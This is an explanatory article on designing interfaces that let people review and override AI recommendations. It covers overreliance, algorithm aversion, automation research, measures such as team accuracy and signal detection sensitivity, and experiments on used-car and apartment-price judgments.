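# Interface design for human review and override of AI recommendations

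## How a person reviews a model's recommendation

Banks, hospitals, courts and software companies often have an employee review a computer model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The model may be a simple statistical formula or a large machine-learning system, and its recommendation may be a score, an answer, a plan or a proposed action. The reviewer can accept, adjust or refuse the recommendation, and a final decision that departs from it is called an override. Interface design for review and override covers what the screen displays, which values the reviewer can alter, when a choice becomes final and whether anyone can reverse it. Much of the difficulty is in helping the reviewer catch the model's errors without changing its correct answers.

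### A loan application

Suppose a customer asks a bank for a loan of $15,000. The loan officer's screen shows a score of 48 out of 100, a pass mark of 60 and a recommendation to refuse. The officer opens the file, and the monthly income of $2,400 looks low to her. The customer has two jobs, and the record leaves out the second payslip, worth another $1,100 a month. She changes the income to $3,500, and the score rises to 57, still below the pass mark. Three missed payments in a row two years ago now count most against the customer, but a letter in the file explains that the customer was in hospital at the time and has since paid in full. The model has no input for such a letter. The officer chooses "approve", gives her reason and presses the button that sends the customer an acceptance letter.

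The officer noticed a possible error and judged it by comparing the recorded income with the payslips. She then changed an input to the model and, later, the decision itself. Pressing the button was the commit, the step that makes a provisional choice final. Until then she could have altered anything without consequence. Undo is used only if necessary. If the second payslip turns out to belong to somebody else, the bank can reset the income field to $2,400 in a second, but it cannot take back a letter that the customer has already read.

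Each step depends on the ones before it. If the screen had shown only the score and the word "refuse", the officer could still have overridden the recommendation but would have had much less reason to do so.

### Noticing and judging

Design guidelines have tended to focus on what happens after the user spots a problem. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), for instance, recommends making it easy to dismiss an unwanted AI service and to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, argue that people cannot recover from an error they have not noticed. They call an interface AI-resilient when it helps people notice the choices an AI system has made and gives them enough context to judge whether those choices are right, or right for them. Ideally, users can do both without much extra effort.

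Their main example is a web search. Glassman looked up how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI-generated answer gave rates of between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35. A second automated answer further down gave the same figures, which seemed to confirm them, but both answers cited the same website. When Glassman opened the page behind the second answer, she found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproductive technology, where clinics often transfer several embryos at once. The answers had also left out the rate for women under 35, which was higher still. The numbers were accurate, and nothing on the results page gave a reader reason to doubt them. A search about folate in pregnancy went better, largely by luck, because two automated answers differed tenfold and so she checked the sources.

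An earlier draft of *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman and Kummerfeld, 2024) sorts the ways a choice can escape attention. Some choices are invisible. When a spam filter removes a genuine message, the recipient will discover the error only by looking in the spam folder, whereas anyone can see and fix the error when junk gets through. Other choices are visible, but the user is attending to something else, cannot tell what has changed, mistakes the choice for a fact, or does not make the effort to think about it (most people scroll past terms and conditions). A bank can easily create the first problem by showing the officer only the applications that the model would refuse, because she then never sees a mistaken approval.

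Glassman and Kummerfeld set a demanding standard for judging a recommendation. The user needs enough context to form a well-informed opinion in parallel with the AI system and, on a stricter version, enough that no further information would change the user's choice. An accurate explanation of the model's answer can fall short of this standard. The loan model's explanation could correctly attribute the score to a low income and still repeat the wrong income figure. Confidence scores can also fall short because, as Glassman and colleagues point out, a system's estimate of its own uncertainty can be badly off. The score then doesn't protect the user when the system is confidently wrong.

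Glassman and Kummerfeld offer one interface that they believe fully satisfies their definition. It shows the full document instead of an AI summary, and a language model fades the less important words to shades of grey. A reader who disagrees with the model's choice can read the grey words. In user studies, readers answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately than with ordinary text. Earlier versions let readers hide the faintest words, which Glassman and Kummerfeld count as a loss of resilience because readers cannot object to the omission of a word they cannot see.

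This argument is conceptual, supported by a handful of worked examples and one system. It is a good argument that noticing has to come first, but it does not measure how often reviewers fail to notice. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) applies the same two prerequisites to lawyers' work, where an unnoticed or misjudged AI choice can have especially serious consequences.

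### Four outcomes and two opposite failures

A recommendation is correct or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Correct acceptance | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Corrective override |

Underreliance means rejecting correct recommendations, and each detrimental override is an instance of it. A corrective override always produces the right answer in a yes-or-no decision, but it may not when the reviewer sets an amount. For example, an officer who rejects a loan limit that is too low can replace it with one that is far too high.

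The loan officer's override was corrective if the customer repays and detrimental if the customer defaults, which the bank will find out only over the following years. Had she refused the loan, the bank would probably never have learned whether the customer would have repaid. Researchers who use the four outcomes to measure reliance therefore usually work with cases whose answers they already know. Some tasks have no such answer. Glassman and Kummerfeld note that when the right choice depends on the user's own goals and tastes, as in writing, only the user can judge whether the AI system chose badly.

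Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer out of excessive trust, or merely to save time. They also argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make errors harder to detect because they state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. In one case they cite, lawyers submitted a court brief without knowing that six of its citations, produced by a language model, were to cases that did not exist.

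Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done on the course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

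The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. However, participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten cases, whereas a loan officer can decide on each recommendation separately. The result is therefore more relevant to whether people stop using a model than to which of its recommendations they override.

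Controls meant to make reviewers more sceptical, or more willing to accept recommendations, often change how readily they accept correct and wrong recommendations alike, which makes it hard to treat each failure separately. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an algorithm more if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This helps when the algorithm is right, but may also make people more likely to accept its errors.

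Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 loan applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation gets 90 decisions right. If a warning on the screen makes her override one recommendation in five, but doesn't help her judge which ones to doubt, she makes on average 2 corrective overrides and 18 detrimental ones, leaving 74 right decisions. To beat the model alone, she must override wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides correct ones. If the model is right 99 times in 100, she must do so at more than 99 times the rate. The interface needs to help her tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, and generally encouraging her to accept or override more often does not do that.

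### What automation research had already found

Engineers and psychologists encountered these problems decades before anyone used a language model at work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person and a computer might divide control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and introduced a widely cited scale with ten levels of automation. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves (later called management by consent). One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time (management by exception). At the top, the computer acts and ignores the person. Critics objected to putting everything on a single scale, and later versions distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying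 it out. The distinction matters in the loan example because the officer had full authority over the choice, but the error came in earlier, when the bank gathered the payslips.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined what remains for people to do once machines take over routine work, mainly in industrial plants. One remaining task is monitoring, which people do badly. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. If it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable,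 which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Detailed checking requires the computer to use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Bainbridge also reported a failure other than automation bias, in which operators at one plant switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. A standard example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system as the ship drifted off course and ran aground in 1995. Operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse. They used the term abuse for the practice of designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving people to do the rest, which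 can promote both misuse and disuse.

They attribute much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose a warning flags nine in ten wrong loan recommendations but also one in ten correct ones. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, then among 1,000 recommendations the warning flags 9 wrong ones and 99 correct ones. Eleven in twelve warnings are false, so it is not unreasonable for an officer to learn to ignore them.

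### Reviewing an agent's actions

The loan officer in the example reviews one prediction about one customer. She would have more to review if the bank gave the whole application to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. The agent would collect the payslips, record the income, order a credit report, work out what the customer can afford, draft the letter and email it. If it missed the second payslip at the start, the letter would be wrong even if every later action was correct given what came before. If the officer read only the letter, she would see a well-written refusal. To review everything, she would have to trace back through the whole sequence, where most of the actions would be fine, and Bainbridge thought people were bound to fail at that kind of monitoring.

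An agent also changes when the officer can intervene. With a single prediction, she can keep everything inside the bank until she commits to a decision. An agent may commit the bank several times before anyone looks at the result, for example by ordering a credit report. Overriding it can then mean refusing one proposed action, stopping the agent halfway or taking over the task. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) includes among its principles that users should be able to interrupt an automated process temporarily and take control, and that the system should let them revise unwanted effects.

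Taking over a task partway through is hard. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who halts an AI agent before it sends a letter is like an operator who has just arrived. She has to reconstruct what the agent has read, assumed and already done before she can safely carry on.

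The four outcomes also become harder to assign, because each action can be correct or wrong, and so can the whole plan. An officer may approve five sensible actions in a row and still end up with a refusal the customer did not deserve.

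## How researchers measure good and bad overrides

Most experiments on overriding involve systems simpler than agents. Participants work through a series of separate cases with known answers, and a model makes a recommendation on each. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that people did not follow, is the easiest figure to report but is nearly useless on its own.

The same override rate can lead to very different decision quality, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example of ten yes-or-no decisions. The model is right on seven, and the reviewer overrides three, an override rate of 30%. If the reviewer overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten final decisions are right. If the reviewer overrides three correct ones instead, only four are right.

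Related figures have the same weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its recommendation. Neither figure shows whether agreeing or switching was wise. Twenty also collected ratings of feelings such as trust, but a person can report high trust in a model whose recommendations merely tend to match their opinions.

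### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people often move part of the way towards the recommendation. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop's buyer expects to sell 600 umbrellas, a model recommends ordering 800, and she settles on 650. She has moved 50 of the 200 units between her estimate and the model's, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the recommendation, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the recommendation, because the difference between them, which is the denominator, is zero.

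Like the override rate, weight of advice doesn't measure whether people were right to rely on a recommendation as much as they did. If customers want 780 umbrellas, the buyer's adjustment reduced her error from 180 to 130, but a weight of 0.9 would have reduced it to zero. If they want 620, her adjustment increased the error from 20 to 30, and the ideal weight was 0.1. The measure becomes informative when researchers calculate it separately for good and bad recommendations. A helpful interface would raise the weight people give to good recommendations and lower the weight they give to bad ones.

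### Tasks with two possible answers

Yes-or-no tasks allow an exact account of what overriding does to accuracy. Let A be the model's accuracy, x the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and y the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. A final decision can be right in only two ways: the reviewer accepts a correct recommendation, which happens in A·x of all cases, or overrides a wrong one, which happens in (1 − A)·y of them. So:

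team accuracy = A·x + (1 − A)·y

The model alone would score A. Subtracting A gives the reviewer's contribution:

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·y − A·(1 − x)

The first term is the share of all cases that are corrective overrides, and the second is the share that are detrimental overrides. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are of wrong recommendations, whatever the model's accuracy. If the model is right three times in four, the reviewer has to override wrong recommendations at more than three times the rate of correct ones to raise accuracy, compared with nine times in the loan example.

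When there are three or more possible answers, a reviewer can correctly reject a recommendation but then choose another wrong answer, so y should include only the overrides that reach the right answer. Researchers can also use team accuracy to compare interfaces that make recommendations with those that don't, such as hypothesis-driven interfaces, which present evidence for each possible answer.

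### An experiment with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking price in each of 16 used-car listings was reasonable or overpriced. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. The language model GPT-5.1 made the recommendations, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on 75% of them. All the participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional.

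The model was multi-modal, meaning that it combined different kinds of input, in this case photographs and technical specifications. Mishra and colleagues wanted to know whether people would review its recommendations better if they could see what it concluded from each kind of input separately. They divided the participants into four groups of 60:

- The first group saw only the overall recommendation.
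- The second also saw the separate photo-based and specification-based assessments.
- The third saw the overall recommendation with a short written explanation.
- The fourth saw the overall recommendation and both separate assessments, each with its own explanation.

Across the four groups, participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations. Overrides of correct recommendations accounted for 20.8 percentage points of this, and overrides of wrong ones for 9.7. Fewer than a third of the overrides were therefore corrective, when half were needed to break even. Participants accepted 72.3% of the correct recommendations and overrode 38.8% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives a team accuracy of 0.75 × 0.723 + 0.25 × 0.388, or about 64%. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%.

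Accuracy rose as the display showed more information, from 61.8% in the first group to 63.1%, 63.9% and 66.9% in the others. Explanations added about three points on average, enough to pass the preregistered statistical test, but the separate assessments added about two and did not pass.

Accuracy alone would favor the fullest display, which the fourth group used. That group was more accurate than the first because it accepted more recommendations, both correct and wrong. It accepted 77.4% of the correct ones, compared with 67.8% in the first group, and overrode only 35.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 43.8%. This raised overall accuracy because correct recommendations outnumbered wrong ones three to one. If the model had been right on only 40% of the listings, the same two changes would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

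Schoeffer and colleagues had already proved that accuracy can rise in this way even if people cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones at all. In the loan example, an officer who had been overriding at random and stopped overriding would go from 74 right decisions in 100 to 90.

The separate assessments changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. On those listings, showing them raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overriding of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed each figure by less than one percentage point. Agreement did not make a recommendation more likely to be correct, because the researchers had fixed the model's accuracy at 75% whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

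Mishra and colleagues suggest that the added displays described how the model reached its answer but gave no further evidence about the car. They compare this with experiments on apartment prices, in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors. Participants never found out which of their answers were right, so the experiment does not show whether people would learn to use a conflict that actually predicted errors.

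### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones and how readily the reviewer overrides recommendations in general. Psychologists have long used the theory to study tasks such as spotting a faint signal among noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI systems.

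Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides (the same as y) and F the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides (1 − x). The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average than correct ones, but the bell curves of suspicion for the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, and it is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. The reviewer leans towards accepting when c is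 positive and towards overriding when it is negative.

In the used-car experiment, H was 0.388 and F was 0.277, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.31 and a c of 0.44. This d′ means very low sensitivity. A reviewer given one wrong and one correct recommendation would find the wrong one more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The last two columns below apply the formulas to each group separately.

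| What participants saw | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations overridden | Team accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The criterion nearly doubles from the most basic display to the most detailed. Sensitivity ranges from 0.24 to 0.38, but chance could easily produce a gap that size because each group saw only about 240 wrong recommendations.

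To raise sensitivity, a screen has to show something that tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. The payslips beside the recorded income did this for the loan officer. A confidence score can also do this if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In a mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate model leads to better decisions than a more accurate one because its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and how the screen presented information during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors.

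Other controls mainly move the criterion. A general warning, like the one in the loan example, should lower it, and requiring a written reason for each override should raise it.

The best criterion for overriding a recommendation depends on how common errors are and on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to override when the signs of trouble are at least β times as likely to accompany a wrong recommendation as a correct one. β is the ratio of correct to wrong recommendations, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes when a recommendation is correct to the stakes when it is wrong. The stakes for a correct recommendation are the benefit of leaving it alone plus the harm of changing it, and the stakes for a wrong one are the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it.

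With equal stakes and a model that is right 75% of the time, β is 3. The best value of c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, or about 3.6 for the used-car participants. With that criterion, they would override almost nothing and score 75%, the same as the model. Changing only the criterion could not have raised their score noticeably above that. With a sensitivity of 1, they would have scored 78% at the best criterion, and with a sensitivity of 2, 87%.

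Unequal stakes can reverse the advice. If missing an error does nine times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, β falls from 3 to 1/3, and frequent overriding makes sense even though it lowers accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes stakes in its measure by comparing people's results with the payoff a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect in the same task. It divides the shortfall into two losses, one from following the model too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell cases apart.

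Sensitivity is hard to measure for one person. Each participant in the used-car study saw only four wrong recommendations, and anyone who overrode all four would have an H of 1, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the total, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. Pooling everyone's answers avoids the problem but hides differences between careful and careless reviewers.

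### Comparing the team with the model alone

To tell whether people's overrides helped, researchers need to compare their performance with a model to the model's performance alone, not only to their own performance without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input.

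Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By this measure, combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. Displaying an explanation or the model's confidence made no significant difference on average.

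The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that produced both results with the same interface and a model that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone at identifying fake hotel reviews and 69% with the model, so their detrimental overrides outnumbered their corrective ones by four in every hundred cases. In a bird-classification task, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model, which in signal detection terms means a higher d′. That is plausible, but their meta-analysis did not test it.

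Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier collection. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall estimate is based on a small part of the evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI system alone. For the rest, more than nine in ten, it is impossible to tell whether the person improved on what the system would have done alone.

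In the newer collection, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The used-car experiment suggests one reason for caution, because people who simply accept more recommendations from a stronger model will also improve on their unaided performance. Results varied enormously between experiments in both collections, so neither average is much use for predicting how a particular screen will perform.

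### What laboratory results leave out

Accepting a recommendation is not always a sign of relying on it. A loan officer who had already decided to refuse an application does not depend on the model when it also recommends refusal. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance at all when a person's first answer matches the recommendation. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore included a procedure in which people answer first, see the recommendation and then make a final choice. This allows two more precise measures:

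- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to a correct recommendation after a wrong first answer.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the recommendation is wrong.

The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. The models were right 77% of the time, and people's own answers differed from the model's in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the model's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the model was wrong. Counting only these disagreements, c is about −0.63, which indicates a strong lean towards overriding.

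If a researcher had recorded only the final decisions in the same cases, and people never abandoned an answer the model shared, people would appear to accept 82% of correct recommendations and override 45% of wrong ones. That gives a c of about +0.52, a lean towards accepting. The used-car experiment did not record first answers, so its positive criterion does not show that participants deferred to the model. Many may have reached the same answer on their own. (Berger and colleagues define a hit as accepting a correct recommendation, which reverses the sign of c in their figures.) Asking for a first answer would help distinguish deference from agreement, but it may also change how people treat the recommendation.

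The people in these experiments also differ from reviewers at work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and that seven simulated the AI. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A professional may know much more about the cases, which should raise sensitivity, but may also be in a hurry or worry about blame for an override that goes wrong. The used-car participants had little to lose, since they received £2.50 however well they did. Some experiments do recruit specialists. Berger and colleagues' datasets include decisions by dermatologists and by doctors who perform colonoscopies.

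Wrong recommendations are also usually far more common in the laboratory than at work. Models often fail at some hard real tasks, such as predicting whether an offender will be rearrested, but in many routine uses they rarely make errors. If reviewers overrode a model that is right 99% of the time at the same rates as the used-car participants, the team's accuracy would be 72%. This would probably never happen, because reviewers would soon notice that the model was nearly always right and override it less.

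Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the AI's errors if it made fewer of them. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to rely too much on automation that performs well, and Bainbridge had described how badly people monitor a display on which little happens. An experiment in which one recommendation in four is wrong cannot measure how far a reviewer's attention falls when only one in a hundred is wrong. Testing that directly would require many more decisions. Each group in the used-car experiment made 960 decisions, about 240 of them on wrong recommendations. With a model that was right 99% of the time, each group would have had to make 24,000 decisions to see as many wrong recommendations.

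## Showing the reviewer how the model works

Participants in the used-car experiment could barely tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. Designers often try to help reviewers spot errors by showing how the model reached its recommendation, hoping that someone who can follow the steps will see where the model went wrong.

### What a screen can display

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A screen that lists the coefficients therefore shows the entire calculation. Other displays give a partial or indirect view:

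- Feature importance estimates how much each input contributed to one recommendation. For a complex model, one common method fits a simple model to its behaviour on cases close to the one under review.
- A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its recommendation is right.
- Similar cases are earlier ones that resemble the current case, shown with their outcomes.
- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces before its answer. Some products display the trace itself, while others display a summary of it or an explanation generated after the answer.

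Some displays also let the reviewer vary an input or edit the model, but the evidence below concerns displays that people can only read.

Any of these might have helped the loan officer. If the screen had listed low income as the main reason for refusal, she would have had cause to compare the income field with the payslips. But an explanation can also make a recommendation more convincing. An officer who sees that the model recommended refusal because of low income may find that reasonable and not check the income figure.

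### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested these possibilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), others had one with eight, and half of each group saw the coefficients. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the screen presented the model.

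The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments were traps. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The model valued it at:

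3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The screen rounded this to $1.5 million. The prediction for the same apartment with one bathroom would have been $816,000. Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted about $1.2 million and the eight-input model about $1.1 million.

Seeing the two coefficients helped people understand the model. They guessed its predictions better than the other groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the published test statistics. A later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that the largest gap between groups was $129,000. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst.

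This understanding did not lead them to use the model better. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients followed the model about as closely as people who had the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden (the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions. Average errors in the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

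On apartment 12, seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at correcting its inflated prediction. The published statistics imply that people who saw them gave estimates about $37,000 closer to the prediction than people who did not. People shown two coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's figure.

For apartment 11, showing people the model's coefficients did not significantly change how far their estimates were from its prediction, but it made the estimates less accurate by about 0.36 standard deviations. Both can be true because an estimate can be equally far above or below the prediction. People without a model did best on this apartment, although they had done much worse on the ordinary ones.

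The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused people from elsewhere in the United States. The results were much the same. For apartment 12, which the model now mistakenly priced at $150,000, showing the coefficients moved people's estimates about $7,000 closer to the model's price.

### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes. One is information overload. A person studying coefficients has less attention for the apartment itself, and may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The other is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the coefficients guessed well, so when the model overpriced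 an apartment, the number on their screen was too high. Those who could not see the coefficients tended to assume that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants made a first estimate for all twelve apartments before seeing the model, then went through them again with its predictions. This time, showing the model's coefficients made no detectable difference to how well people corrected its predictions for either of the unusual apartments. This may be because making a first estimate led people to look properly at each layout, or because they gave their own number instead of guessing the model's prediction. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

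A small preliminary study showed why people needed to make their first estimates before any contact with the model. When people alternated between estimating an apartment's price and seeing the model's answer, those who saw two coefficients soon began making first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the coefficients and were applying them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. Half of them saw a red message above each apartment with an odd layout, warning of "an unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people were again worse at correcting the model when they could see its coefficients. With the message, the difference disappeared for apartment 12 and was no longer statistically significant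 for an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

Apartment 12 appeared in all four experiments, so its results can be compared directly. The effects below are calculated from the published test statistics. The counts leave out people who had no model or who believed the predictions came from a human expert.

| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the model when they saw coefficients |
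|---|---|---|
| 1: Manhattan prices | 998 | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2: Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: First estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: No warning message | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: Warning message | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which had no anchor, so overload explains it better than anchoring does, although nobody measured where participants were looking. The effect is small to moderate, and the evidence comes from a few extreme apartments, a linear model and participants who were not property experts.

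The warning message is promising because it directs attention to the case and away from the model. However, the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would overprice, so every warning was justified. A bank's software would have to detect unusual applications by itself, and the model would be right about many of them. The experiment did not test how often a warning would lead people to override a correct prediction.

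Coefficients are still useful to someone with more time. The researchers designed apartment 12 by reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price. A bank's analysts could look for similar weaknesses before any loan officer used the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients from people making individual decisions until they ask to see them.

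### The cost of checking

Someone looking at apartment 12 could use the coefficients to check the model's arithmetic, but would learn nothing about whether anyone would pay $1.5 million for the apartment. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is the usual reason explanations fail. According to the paper, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the recommendation is correct, and making the model's reasoning clear is not enough. The paper also argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

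Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing the line and seeing whether it crosses a wall. On the day of a loan decision, an officer has no equivalent test for a prediction about whether the customer will repay. The officer can verify at most some of the information used to make the prediction, such as the customer's income.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took real effort, about as much as doing the task. A person then gains little by reading the explanation, and may as well do the task unaided or accept the AI's answer. Their own experiments provide evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without any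 extra measure to force people to think.

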